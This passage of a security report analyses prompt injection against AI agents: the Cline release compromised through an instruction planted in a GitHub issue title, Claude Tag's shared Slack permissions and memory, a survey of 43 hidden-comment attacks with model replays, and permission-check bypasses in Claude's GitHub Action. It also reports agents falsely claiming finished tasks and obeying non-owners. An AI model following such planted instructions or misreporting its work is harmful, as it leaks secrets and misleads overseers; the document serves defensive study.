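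The critics' argument is stronger for these workflows than for general assistants, because a workflow has one job that its maintainers wrote down in advance. A workflow that answers strangers in a public repository seldom needs to read private ones, and without that access the agent couldn't have leaked the file, however the issue was worded.

GitHub still shares the responsibility, because its guardrails show that it foresaw the danger. The guardrails apparently depended on the model refusing, which is why a change of wording could defeat them. GitHub could instead stop a job that reads private repositories from commenting in public ones. Noma is right that a patch won't make the model ignore planted instructions, but ordinary software could still prevent this leak.

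### The altered Cline release

The earlier attacks in this section were demonstrations, but the Cline case involved a real company, an unknown attacker and software that people installed. Cline is an open-source coding agent that runs in a developer's editor or from the command line. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow that used Claude to triage new issues. Any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands, according to the company's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026).

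The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the workflow within days. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) explains how an attacker could use an issue title to reach Cline's publishing keys. The workflow pasted the title into Claude's prompt. Khan's title contained a fake tool error and an instruction to install a helper package before continuing. The package came from a fork he controlled, and installing a package can run a script that comes with it, so Claude ran his code without seeing it.

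Khan tested this on a copy of Cline's repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package every time. The same model was the hardest to attack in the public competition described earlier, though the results are only loosely comparable because Khan doesn't say how many attempts he made and the contestants faced different tasks. Khan's text was in the prompt itself, and installing a missing tool is a normal step in a developer's work, so little about the request suggested an attack.

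Code on the triage machine couldn't do much directly. The job could read the repository and write to issues, and its only important secret was an API key for Claude. However, it shared GitHub's cache, a store of files that jobs reuse to save time, with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker could push the genuine files out of the cache and replace them with his own. The publishing job would run his files that night, and he could take its keys, which could also publish the main version of Cline.

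Cline had limited the triage job's permissions, but the shared cache made this sensible precaution ineffective. Similarly, a weak agent in ServiceNow could pass its task to a stronger one. The Cline attacker didn't need to mislead a second model, though. Once his code was running, he could complete the rest of the attack with conventional techniques that Khan and others had already documented.

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026, followed up several times and got no answer. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. The next day someone emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to have working Cline credentials. Khan forwarded the claim, and Cline told him on 11 February that it had revoked every old key.

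On 17 February someone used the remaining npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. It matched the previous version except for one added instruction, which installed the AI agent OpenClaw on the developer's computer. The release was available for about eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes a figure of about 4,000 downloads. Automated build systems also download packages, so the number of developers affected may be lower than the headline's 4,000.

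Rizwan stresses that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and that the release contained no malicious code. But the attacker chose what to publish, and he could just as easily have used the token to release something harmful.

### How far the agent was to blame

*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) gives the best evidence that the attack began with the triage agent. Bargury used an archive of public GitHub activity to recover a deleted issue from Cline's repository. An account whose name imitated GitHub's automation had opened it on 28 January, almost two weeks before Khan published. Its title closely matched one of Khan's test titles and named a package containing a script that fetched more code. The attacker closed the issue within five minutes and changed its title to "user error".

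The attacker had probably found the method in Khan's test repository, which was public at the time. Khan said in a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database that he didn't openly test the attack on Cline's own repository. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter proving a point, because the account had tried a different attack on another company's test repository the day before and the eventual payload was benign.

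Khan also found that Cline's nightly publishing jobs failed in an unusual way between 31 January and 3 February, and that the failures matched the pattern his own cache-tampering tool leaves. The planted title therefore came first, then the signs of cache tampering, then the use of a publishing token.

No published log shows Claude installing the package in Cline's repository. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have used the triage workflow but doesn't say that this attacker did. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the attacker stole the token, and Khan called the triage workflow only "the most obvious path". Still, the sequence of events and Khan's successful tests make it very likely that the attacker got in through the agent.

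The agent played no part in the last step, because Cline had removed it eight days before the altered release. Revoking the right token would have prevented that release, whatever Claude had done in January. Answering Khan's first report would probably have prevented the theft as well. Willison (2026) also blames Cline's slow handling of the report and the cache that the two jobs shared.

Rizwan accepts that the triage workflow was a mistake and calls such a setup "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Cline abandoned AI triage instead of trying to make the agent better at resisting planted text, and said that any future automation would be read-only and have no shell. It also stopped its publishing jobs from using the cache and replaced the long-lived npm token with a system that ties each release to a particular job and version of the code.

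## Agents that take requests from everyone in a channel

Cline's triage agent followed outsiders' instructions because a workflow pasted their text into its prompt. Some newer agents take requests from many people by design. They sit in a chat channel, have their own accounts in the company's other systems, and answer any member who addresses them. A low-privilege member may be able to get data from those systems without hidden text or a victim to trigger the agent, by asking for it openly and reading the agent's reply in the channel.

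The main example is Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in Slack on 23 June 2026 for business customers and still labels a public beta. Members type "@Claude" and describe a task. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), each channel has one Claude that works with everyone, so one person can pick up a task where another left it. Three security firms have published reviews of the product, and none reported a real breach.

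### Whose permissions Claude Tag uses

In a Slack channel, Claude uses its own accounts, not those of the person asking. An administrator might create an account for Claude in the company's analytics database and save the credentials in a bundle, a named set of connections, code repositories and instructions. She can attach the bundle to all of Slack, one workspace or one channel. Everyone in a channel the bundle covers can then use its connections through Claude. Anthropic says that what Claude can do "never changes based on who asked".

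Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains that a member who can't open a repository can ask Claude to read it, if the administrator has given the channel that access. Anthropic calls this unusual but necessary because agents now run scheduled jobs long after the person who asked has logged off. Also, when three engineers and a product manager are steering the same task, no single person's permissions would always be the right ones.

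The design has an advantage over ServiceNow's, where the agents ran with the administrator's rights. A member who plants a message in a Slack channel gains nothing when a manager triggers Claude there, because Claude's shared connections in that channel give them both the same access. Anthropic says a shared channel can therefore "never become a side door into someone's private documents".

That claim depends on how the administrator set up the connections. According to Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026), a bundle's connection to a service such as Google Drive reuses the login of the administrator who made it. If she used her personal account, everyone in the channel can reach her documents through Claude. Anthropic warns administrators to always connect a dedicated account instead.

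Tenable, a security firm that describes itself as Anthropic's partner, contrasts Claude Tag with Slack's own GitHub app, which uses each person's GitHub login and shows them only what they could already see. Tenable reported its concerns about the access model to Anthropic on 30 June 2026. Anthropic explained the design within three hours and later passed Tenable's comments on the setup process to its product team. ServiceNow also called its agents' behaviour intended, but Anthropic had published its explanation six days before Tenable's report.

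Access depends on the channel, so whoever controls a channel's membership decides who gets its access. In most Slack workspaces anyone can join a public channel, and Anthropic warns that anyone who joins gets whatever the channel's bundles grant. It advises administrators to keep powerful credentials in private channels.

An administrator can attach a bundle to every channel whose name matches a pattern, such as all incident channels, and Claude then joins new public channels that match. Anthropic points out that anyone who can rename a channel can make it match. So if a company lets ordinary staff create public channels, an employee could create a channel with a matching name, and Claude would join it with the incident team's connections.

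### Who can instruct it

By default, anyone in a connected Slack workspace can use Claude in channels, even without a Claude account, according to Anthropic. Any member can then redirect the work by replying in the thread. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*, one person asks for a summary of launch preparations, and a colleague tells Claude to include some suppliers' quotes without tagging it. Nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that Claude gives a manager's instruction more weight than a junior colleague's.

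Administrators can limit Claude to members of the company's Claude organisation or, on the Enterprise plan, to people with certain roles. Anthropic doesn't offer a list of permitted users for a single channel. A company that wants only its finance staff to query the accounts through Claude would need to put its connection to the accounts in a private channel with no one else in it.

Restricting a member from using Claude doesn't keep his text away from the model. If he replies in a colleague's thread, Claude receives his words marked as coming from someone who can't use it, and may read them as context but doesn't act on them. He can no longer make requests openly, but he can still try planting instructions in text Claude reads, and the company depends on the model treating them as information, not as requests.

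By default, anyone in a channel who belongs to the Claude organisation can also influence later sessions by editing the channel's standing instructions, which Claude reads in every new thread there. Administrators can stop members from editing them. Anthropic describes these instructions as guidance and tells administrators not to rely on them to block actions.

Pluto Security, a security vendor, tried to misuse this setting while testing Claude Tag in a live workspace. It wrote a channel instruction saying that commands in pasted tickets were approved in advance, then gave Claude a ticket containing a command. Claude followed the harmless part of the instruction but refused the command and flagged it as an injection.

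Pluto had more success with routines, which are jobs that Claude runs on a schedule using the channel's connections. One member created a daily job with a single sentence, and nobody had to approve it. Such a job keeps running if its creator leaves the organisation, but stops if someone removes the creator from the channel. Any other member can change or disable it.

Whether automated messages can instruct Claude is disputed. Many channels receive bot posts, such as alerts or web form submissions, which may contain text by people who have no Slack account. Tego AI (2026), which is developing security controls for agents, reported that Claude responded to bot posts containing the plain text "@Claude" rather than a real Slack mention. In its demonstration, bot messages got Claude to retrieve internal information, publish it in Slack and delete the original.

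Anthropic classed the report as informative and disputed that such messages start a session under the default settings. Pluto also found that Claude ignored messages posted through Slack's API. The two firms may have tested different settings or versions. Anthropic says that Claude doesn't reply to bots in channels shared with another company, but its access page lists no such rule for ordinary channels. Tego advises against using Claude in channels that take in outside content. This makes sense either way, because a member might ask Claude to look at a bot's post that contains planted instructions.

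### What carries over between channels

Claude keeps notes on each channel, and anyone in the channel can read and change them by talking to Claude. What Claude learns in a private channel stays in that channel's notes. Claude also keeps workspace notes, which it can add to from any public channel and reads in every channel, including private ones.

Pluto had Claude save a harmless invented fact in one public channel. Another user, who had never joined that channel, then asked about the fact in a second public channel and received it word for word, with a link to the original message. Claude later mentioned the fact when answering an open question that hadn't referred to it, and added that other people had recently asked about it. When Pluto saved the same fact in a private channel, it didn't appear in a public one. Claude refused to save a value that Pluto called an access code, but saved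 it once Pluto described it as something less sensitive.

A junior employee could use these notes to spread a false statement by telling it to Claude in a public channel. A manager working in a private channel might later receive it as an established fact. This might take less effort than the attack in the ConfusedPilot example, where the saleswoman had to write a report that matched the director's question and share it with him. Pluto tested only a harmless statement, and a manager who thought to check could follow the link to the original message.

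Private channels were better protected in Pluto's tests. When a non-member asked Claude to summarise a private channel, Claude reported that it couldn't find the channel. Claude read the channel when a member asked from inside it, but refused when he asked from elsewhere, even when he supplied the channel's identifier. This rule stops non-members from using Claude to read a private channel, but it doesn't keep planted text out. Anthropic says that Claude's workspace search covers all public channels by default. Claude could therefore find a planted public message while working in a private channel and read it alongside the private ones, as Slack AI did in 2024. The attacker would still need a way to get information out of the private channel. An owner can limit the search to channels Claude has joined.

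Channel members may be able to see more than Claude's answer. Anthropic says a link under each result lets anyone in the channel open the full record of the work, including every tool call. It also says the session transcripts it stores include data from connected tools. If the linked record shows the same data, a colleague could see a whole table of figures when Claude's answer gave only the total.

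### Guests and other companies

By default, Claude doesn't work in a channel that includes a Slack guest, or in a Slack Connect channel, which a company shares with another company. In the first invented example, Claude wouldn't have answered the agency guest or the manager in the same channel. Administrators can change this to a "Channel only" setting, which lets Claude work there without its memory or any connections inherited from the workspace. It keeps the connections attached directly to the channel.

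Under this setting, guests can ask Claude for things but can't approve its permission requests. In a channel shared with another company, people from that company can also use the channel's connections, so Anthropic tells administrators to treat those connections as available to that company. An owner can give Claude its full access in a channel with guests, but not in one shared with another company.

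If a guest joins while Claude is working, the conversation restarts with the reduced access when a member next sends a message. This doesn't affect what Claude has already posted. Tenable notes that new members can read a channel's earlier messages, so a guest may find answers Claude posted before they joined.

Whatever the setting, Claude won't search the workspace from a channel that includes a guest, because the results could include content the guest can't see in Slack. Anthropic doesn't limit Claude by who will read the answer when it uses connected systems, where it can give anyone in the channel whatever its own account can open.

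### Tests of whether agents refuse

In Pluto's tests, Claude refused every instruction planted in Slack messages, GitHub issues, repository documents and a repository's configuration. When Pluto asked for a summary of a ticket that contained a command to set up a daily job, Claude summarised the bug and said that a person would have to request the job directly. Pluto cautions that it didn't try every kind of attack and that the model's behaviour can vary, and it advises companies to assume that an attack will eventually succeed.

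A second barrier protects against some leaks even when the model fails. Claude's outgoing requests pass through a proxy that blocks any site the administrator or the default settings haven't allowed. When Pluto asked Claude to contact a server that wasn't allowed, the proxy refused the connection and recorded the attempt. But Slack's link previews could still leak data, because those requests come from Slack's servers, not through Anthropic's proxy. Anthropic doesn't mention link previews in its account of the proxy.

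Pluto's payloads were commands from people who had no authority to give them. Claude has much less reason to refuse an open request from a channel member, since its job is to answer members. The most relevant experiment on open requests is *Agents of Chaos* (2026), in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents in a live laboratory environment. The agents had lasting memory, email accounts, file systems, access to the chat service Discord, and a shell for running commands. Some interactions were ordinary and others were hostile.

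The researchers describe eleven cases. Agents complied with people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and could be misled about who was speaking. In several cases an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system showed otherwise, so an owner who relied on its reports could have missed the damage. The researchers also describe some attempts that failed. They chose the cases as examples in an exploratory study, so the results show that agents can serve the wrong person but not how often they do.

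Those agents had owners, so in principle they could tell who was entitled to instruct them. In a Claude Tag channel, every member is entitled to ask by default, so teaching the model to recognise the right person wouldn't help much. The outcome depends on whose permissions limit the answer.

### One question under three permission designs

Suppose a company's project channel includes a finance manager and a junior marketer. The channel's agent has an account in the accounting system that lets it read the profit margin on every product. The manager's own account also lets her see the margins, but the marketer has no access to them. He asks the agent for the margin on a new jacket.

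| Whose rights limit the agent | The junior asks in the channel | The manager asks in the channel |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | The agent posts the margin | The agent posts the margin, and the junior can read it |
| The requester's | The agent can't open the figure | The agent posts the margin, and the junior can read it |
| Those common to everyone who can read the channel | The agent refuses | The agent refuses, and she has to ask privately |

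If the agent uses its own access rights, the junior can get the margin by asking for it. No permission check fails, and nobody has misled the model. He may not know that the accounting system would have refused him. Anthropic confirms that Claude Tag works this way, so Claude can summarise a document for someone whose own account can't open it.

The accounting system's log would record only that the agent's account had read the margin, so an investigator would need the Slack thread to find out who asked. Claude Tag's log of network requests might not help, because it leaves out GitHub traffic and calls to MCP servers. Pluto confirmed that the log recorded nothing when Claude created a GitHub issue.

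The company can fix this by giving the agent's account fewer rights. Anthropic says in a post that administrators can limit each channel to what its least-privileged member should have. In this example, the administrator would disconnect the margin data, so the manager couldn't get it from the agent in the channel either. The same post says the teams that get the most from Claude give it generous access from the start. Administrators can't fully follow both pieces of advice in a channel whose members have different access rights.

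If the agent uses the requester's rights, it can't look up the margin for the junior. But when the manager asks, it posts the figure where the junior can read it. He could wait for her to ask, or plant a note that makes the agent include margins in another answer, as the agency guest did with the salaries. This design can also expose more than the agent's own account would, because the agent can open anything the manager can.

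Claude Tag offers a version of this design as an option. When a member's request needs one of her own connected tools, such as her calendar, Claude asks her permission to use it. Other people's requests in the thread can't use her tools. She can choose to review every result before Claude posts it. Otherwise, a check holds back results that look sensitive, such as pay records or commercial information. Anthropic says the check doesn't consider whether others in the channel have the same access she does, so it could hold back a figure they may all see or let through an ordinary-looking document only she can open.

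Anthropic also plans an extra check for companies with complex access rules, but hasn't given a date. Claude would act only if both the channel's access and the requester's own permissions allowed it. This would stop the junior from getting the margin by asking for it himself. But the manager's request would pass both checks, and Claude would still post the answer where the junior could see it.

When the manager asks for the margin in the channel, the figure is protected only if the agent limits its answers to what every reader may see. Before posting, the agent would find that the junior may not see the figure and refuse. The manager could still ask in a direct message, where Claude Tag uses the person's own accounts and nobody else sees the reply.

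This design would make the agent much less useful in large channels, because the reader with the fewest permissions would limit what everyone else could ask for. Any employee can usually read a public channel, so in one the agent could post only what the whole company may see. The software would also have to match each Slack member to an account in the accounting system, or attach information-flow labels to the data to record who may see it. Someone who joined the channel later could still read earlier answers, even ones they don't have permission to see.

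The rule also works badly for changes. If the agent could do only what everyone in the channel may do, the manager couldn't have it correct a price that the junior isn't allowed to change. The company would do better to check the rights of the person asking for the change.

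## How often such attacks are found on GitHub

Almost every attack described so far was a researcher's demonstration, which shows what planted text can do but not how often anyone plants it. GitHub is a good place to count, because anyone can read its public issues and pull requests in the same raw form that an agent receives. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million items on GitHub and found 43 attacks, or one in 3.3 million. Both work for Radware, and Nakibly is also at the Technion in Israel. Radware sells protection against attacks, so a finding that they are rare runs against its commercial interest.

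### Searching for hidden text

Nakibly and Babo looked for text that GitHub doesn't display but an agent still receives. They searched issues, pull requests and comments for HTML comments, the method used in the attack on Copilot Agent.

The researchers collected the title and body of every public issue and pull request created between 1 June and 30 September 2026, about 95 million in all. They also used GH Archive, a public record of GitHub events, to add roughly 48 million items going back to August 2025, including comments and reviews. The archive is only a sample, and in August 2026 it held about 2% of the issues in their own collection.

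A first search of one month of items for 3,721 typical attack phrases left 123 candidates after some filtering. Of these, 116 were false alarms, mostly coincidental wording or people discussing prompt injection. Searching for hidden text instead worked in any language and didn't depend on the wording.

After software removed the routine markers that GitHub apps leave behind, about 4.9 million items still contained hidden text. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, flagged 34,448 of them as possibly aimed at an AI agent, and a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, kept 13,141. The researchers excluded 60% of these because they contained only text from the project's own template, which GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request, and not the contributor's own words. They inspected the remaining 5,251 by hand and kept 2,281, about 16 per million items searched.

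The models were poor at recognising attacks. Terra labelled 1,019 of the inspected items as attacks, and the reviewers agreed with only 32. They found the other 11 among items that Terra had put in a milder category. The reviewers never saw the items the models had discarded, so they may have missed some hidden attacks.

Nakibly and Babo compare their 16 per million with about 13 per million pages on the open web, a figure based on *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026). The web figure includes findings from two search services for internet-connected machines, although the 1.2 billion pages in the denominator do not include those services. The pages alone yielded 12,075 findings, or about 10 per million. Khodayari and colleagues also searched for known phrases, so the comparison is only rough.

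### Four uses of hidden text

Most of the hidden text wasn't hostile.

| Use | Findings | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects coordinating their own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent claims an issue so that other agents leave it alone |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 16% | A request that Copilot review a change in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | 15% | A request that agents leave the human contributor's section alone |
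| Attacks | 43 | 2% | An instruction to a project's agent to reveal its keys |

The rate of new findings more than doubled between June and September 2026, from 7.0 to 15.4 per million issues and pull requests. Projects coordinating their own agents caused most of the increase. Attacks showed no clear trend, with 15 in June, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September.

The coordination messages could still help attackers, because anyone who can comment could imitate their plain text, and an agent that didn't check the author might accept the imitation. Across ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 messages that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. They saw no attack that copied a project's real messages, and they didn't test whether the projects' agents check authors.

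### The 43 attacks

Nakibly and Babo counted hidden text as an attack if it tried to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests. In 19 cases, the attacker wanted to steal the agent's secrets. In one, a report to Google's Gemini CLI project described a believable bug but also contained hidden instructions for the agent that finds duplicate issues. The instructions invented a maintenance mode and told the agent to use its shell to store the job's GitHub token under a name that looked like normal output, where a later step might publish it.

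Sixteen attacks tried to get the agent to do something else for the attacker. Eleven of them came from one account, which posted the same issue in eleven of its own repositories on one day. The issue required any agent that took on the work to first follow the account and star its repositories. Without these eleven, the total number of attacks falls to 32, or about one in 4.5 million items.

Another of the sixteen involved a small game on Discord. Players could suggest features, a bot filed the suggestions as GitHub issues, and the owner's coding agent implemented them. One player's request for a new command contained a hidden instruction to award the player a million points whenever anyone used the command, and to keep this secret during review. The player had no rights over the game's code and needed only the ordinary suggestion feature.

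The last eight attacks tried to forge an agent's verdict. In a Microsoft project, a hidden note told the agent screening a new issue that someone had already reviewed the issue and that it must pass.

Attackers often chose their targets carefully. Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed a particular kind of agent that the project ran, usually one that triaged issues. Nineteen were in repositories owned by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, a search software company. Nine named the agent's actual tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned only from the project's workflow files.

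It's unclear how many of the attackers were hostile. Nakibly and Babo excluded 11 declared, harmless security tests, as well as tests that owners ran on their own projects. They kept six probes that sent data to request-recording services, which researchers favour but a thief could use to collect real keys. Several attacks targeted projects with bug-bounty programmes, so some attackers may have hoped for a reward, like those Guan received for Comment and Control. Nakibly and Babo don't estimate what share of the 43 were tests.

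Of the 35 attacks whose author still had an account, half came from accounts at least 2.8 years old at the time, and two came from accounts less than a month old. This suggests that throwaway accounts are less common than one might expect, although the figures exclude accounts that GitHub or their owners had since deleted. A researcher with nothing to hide might well use an established account, but a thief could also use one.

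On 10 November 2026, the planted text in 34 of the 43 attacks was still online and unchanged. Only one attacked project had removed the item. Some maintainers had closed the issues, but an agent can still read a closed issue.

### Replaying the attacks on five models

Nakibly and Babo didn't find out whether any of the attacks had worked, but they replayed all 43 offline. They gave each model a short prompt for the job that the attack targeted, such as sorting issues. The model could ask to run commands, read files, add labels and post comments, but the software only recorded these requests.

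| Model | Followed the attack | Returned no answer | Pointed out the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Luna followed eight of the 24 attacks aimed at a particular kind of agent, seven fully and one partly, and none of the 19 general ones. Seven of the eight targeted an agent that triaged issues. In one case Luna contacted the attacker's server and printed details of the machine it believed it was running on. Luna had also been the first filter in the search for attacks. Nakibly and Babo had taken precautions against planted text at that stage, but Luna's compliance in the replay is another reason to suspect that the search missed some attacks.

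Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer to 22 of the 43 items. This stopped the attacks but left the issues unsorted. In six runs it returned nothing even after the researchers removed the hidden text.

No model followed an attack once the researchers had stripped out the HTML comments. This was almost certain to happen, because a model can't follow instructions it doesn't receive. The filter works against hidden instructions, but an attacker could write them in the visible part of the issue instead.

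The four resistant models might still fail in real use. The researchers tested each model once on each attack and judged only its first response, so they couldn't see how a longer attack would have ended. Even with no successes in 43 attempts, the true success rate could be several per cent. The attackers also hadn't written their text with these models in mind.

### Why cheap models handle the issues

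A triage agent runs on every new issue, including spam, so its cost grows with the number of people who open issues. GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026) explains that one of GitHub's triage workflows uses the small model GPT-5 mini because telling a documentation report from a bug report doesn't require a large one. A maintainer who tested a small model on ordinary issues would probably agree, because those tests wouldn't show how it responds to planted instructions.

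OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-5.6 Luna* recommends the model for cost-sensitive, high-volume work. In November, Roboflow (2026), which resells access to the model, listed it at $0.20 per million input tokens. At that price, reading a thousand issues of a thousand tokens each would cost 20 cents, plus the agent's instructions and answers.

Not all small models comply, since Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the three Claude models in the replay, followed none of the attacks. But Khodayari and colleagues also found the most compliance among smaller models, up to 8% when the models received web pages as plain text. A project could choose a cheap model that resists known attacks, but it would have to test for that.

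A cheap model can also do more damage than its simple task suggests if other software uses its answer without checking it. GitHub has published a sample workflow in which GPT-4o mini screens every new issue and pull request for spam. The workflow pastes the model's answer directly into a script that then runs, so an attacker who could control the answer might also be able to control the script.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, examined 13,392 workflows that used AI. Their software traced whether an outsider's text could reach an agent's prompt or, through the model's answer, a later script. After checking the results by hand, they judged 496 workflows in 440 repositories exploitable. In 419 of these, the danger came through the model's answer, and in 429 the attacker could use the title or body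 of an issue. They didn't attack the live projects, so some of these workflows may be harder to exploit than they appear.

### What a low rate shows

The low rate of attacks doesn't mean that few projects are vulnerable. Wang and colleagues found exploitable workflows in 440 repositories, while Nakibly and Babo found attacks in 32. One workflow that Wang and colleagues examined, from OpenAI's Codex project, pasted each issue's title and body into the prompt of an agent that chose labels. Any GitHub user could trigger the workflow. Two of the 43 attacks targeted Codex's triage agent in April 2026, and Luna followed both in the replay.

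An average over all of GitHub is also a poor guide for a project that attackers single out. Google's Gemini CLI repository received four of the 43 attacks, the latest in item number 28,901. GitHub numbers a repository's issues and pull requests in a single sequence, so the repository had at least one known attack per 7,200 items, about 460 times the average.

The following illustrative calculation assumes that a project receives 10,000 issues and pull requests a year, that attacks arrive independently, and that the project's agent follows 19% of the attacks, as Luna did.

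| | At GitHub's average rate | At Gemini CLI's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expected attacks in a year | 0.003 | 1.4 |
| Chance of at least one attack | 0.3% | 75% |
| Chance of at least one success | 0.06% | 23% |

An agent that is fairly safe in an obscure project would be a serious liability in a prominent one. The replay didn't include a Gemini model, so the second column doesn't estimate Google's own risk. Two of the four attacks on Gemini CLI arrived on the same day, so they were probably connected. The calculation also ignores repeated attempts by the same attacker.

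The count also leaves out every attack written in visible text. The attacker who probably got into Cline through its triage agent put his instructions in an issue's title, so even a complete search for hidden text would have missed the most serious known case. Invariant's and Noma's demonstrations also used visible text. Hiding the text helps an attacker when a maintainer will read the issue before an agent does, but it matters less when the agent starts within seconds.

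The researchers could not search private workspaces. Attacks may be rarer there than on GitHub, because employees usually write under their own names, but a successful one could expose more. A company could search its own messages and tickets, and Nakibly and Babo have released their detection tool. But a search for hidden text would probably miss instructions written as ordinary messages, like those in the attack on Slack AI.

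## Controls based on who wrote the text and who may see the result

A search for hostile wording misses planted text that resembles ordinary messages, but the software can usually identify the account that posted it. A company can use that information to keep strangers' text away from the agent, or it can let the agent read the text and then restrict its actions. It can also ask staff to approve the agent's actions and choose a model that resists planted instructions.

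### Filtering by author

GitHub's MCP server has an optional filter, called lockdown mode, that checks whether the author of an issue or comment has push access, the right to change a repository's files. When an agent requests an issue by someone without that access, the server returns an error. When it requests an issue's comments, the server leaves out those by people without that access. The filter applies only to public repositories.

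Lockdown mode would have stopped Invariant's attack through the Pacman issue, because the issue's author was a stranger and the agent read the issue through this server. It wouldn't stop a contractor who plants an issue in a private repository he has access to.

The filter can also hide more than it needs to. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) describes a test on two issues in one of GitHub's own repositories, one by an outsider and one by someone who should have had push access. The server refused to return either. It apparently had to look up each author's permissions on GitHub, and the tester's token didn't have access to that information. Someone with the same limited access couldn't use an agent in lockdown mode to study other people's projects.

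In GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub grades each item by its author's relationship to the project. Changes that maintainers have merged rank highest. Text from the project's owners, members and collaborators comes next, then text from outside contributors, then everyone else's. Maintainers choose a minimum grade, and software between the agent and GitHub removes lower-graded items before they reach the model. By default, GitHub admits only the top two grades in public repositories and filters nothing in private ones.

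These filters are awkward for a project that wants strangers to report bugs, because under the default an agent that sorts new issues can't read many of them. GitHub lists issue triage, planning and spam detection among the jobs for which maintainers can safely switch lockdown mode off. GitHub's example of an automated maintenance assistant sets the minimum one level lower, so that the agent can read issues from outside contributors. That still excludes people with no earlier link to the project, and users who find bugs often have none.

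A maintainer can admit a single issue by adding a designated label. But she then has to read strangers' issues before the agent does, which is much of the work the project wanted from the agent. She might also approve a plausible request like the one in GitLost.

The filters work only if the account that posted the text belongs to the person who wrote it. For example, a filter that trusted the bot in the Discord game would have let the player's hidden instruction through.

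Inside a company, author filters would have done little in the earlier cases, because the Slack attacker, the saleswoman in the ConfusedPilot example and Costello's ticket author all had accounts that allowed them to write where they did. A company could let an agent read only text by people with at least the user's rights, but a manager's agent would then miss most of what her staff write.

### A permission check that trusted any GitHub App

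Anthropic's GitHub Action for Claude Code checks who started the agent and, by default, refuses anyone without write access to the repository. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes how an outsider could get past this check. RyotaK works for GMO Flatt Security, which sells security testing and an AI tool that audits code.

The check accepted every GitHub App, a program with its own identity on GitHub, without looking at its permissions. This seems reasonable for an app that a maintainer has installed, but an app can open issues in any public repository, even if nobody there has installed it. An attacker could therefore create an app, install it in their own repository and use it to open an issue in someone else's project. One of the action's two modes also checked that the account belonged to a person, but the other did not.

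RyotaK's issue resembled an error message and led Claude to run commands that read the job's secrets. Claude then wrote the secrets into the issue, where an attacker could read them. They included credentials that an attacker could exchange for a token with the right to change the project's code. Anthropic's own repository for the action ran a similar workflow, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached the projects that depend on it.

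RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by requiring a human account in both modes. He also found that Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues, which many projects had copied, switched the permission check off for everyone. Anthropic's documentation called this setting risky, but a job that sorts strangers' issues can't run without it. RyotaK says the Cline attacker exploited a similar misconfiguration, so the default check would probably have kept that attacker out.

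The example also let an attacker get around the check in projects that had left it on for their main agent. The attacker could steal the sorting job's token, which could edit other people's issues. When a maintainer then mentioned Claude in an issue, the attacker could change the text before Claude read it. The check would still pass because the maintainer had started the job. Anthropic now makes the action ignore text edited after the job starts. It rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10 and paid RyotaK $4,800 in total.

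Tenable (2026) also reported that when a trusted user started the agent on an outsider's pull request, the action loaded a settings file from that request and ran the commands in it. *Claude Code Action Bug*, by Amartya and Sood, describes a later version that checked the permissions of the person who started the job but took its cut-off time for comments from another event, so someone with fewer rights could add text after the check. The agent often reads text written by people other than the one who started the job, and checking that person's permissions doesn't cover theirs.

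Checking that the person who starts a job has rights in the repository would have stopped the attack on Google's agent in Comment and Control, where a stranger's own issue or comment started the job. It wouldn't have stopped the attack on Copilot Agent, because someone with those rights had assigned the issue. Filtering the issue author's text would have stopped that attack.

### Labels for readers and writers

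Information-flow control lets an agent read text from anyone but limits what it can do afterwards. The software labels each piece of data and checks the labels before the agent acts. The idea is much older than language models. *SPA* (2026) traces the rule for secrecy to the Bell–LaPadula model and the rule for integrity, or trustworthiness, to Biba's.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system called FIDES at Microsoft. Its secrecy label can list everyone who may read an item, and its integrity label can list everyone who may have written part of it. Suppose two items have reader lists R₁ and R₂ and writer lists W₁ and W₂. Anything the agent derives from both has these labels:

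- Readers: R₁ ∩ R₂, the people on both lists.
- Writers: W₁ ∪ W₂, the people on either list.

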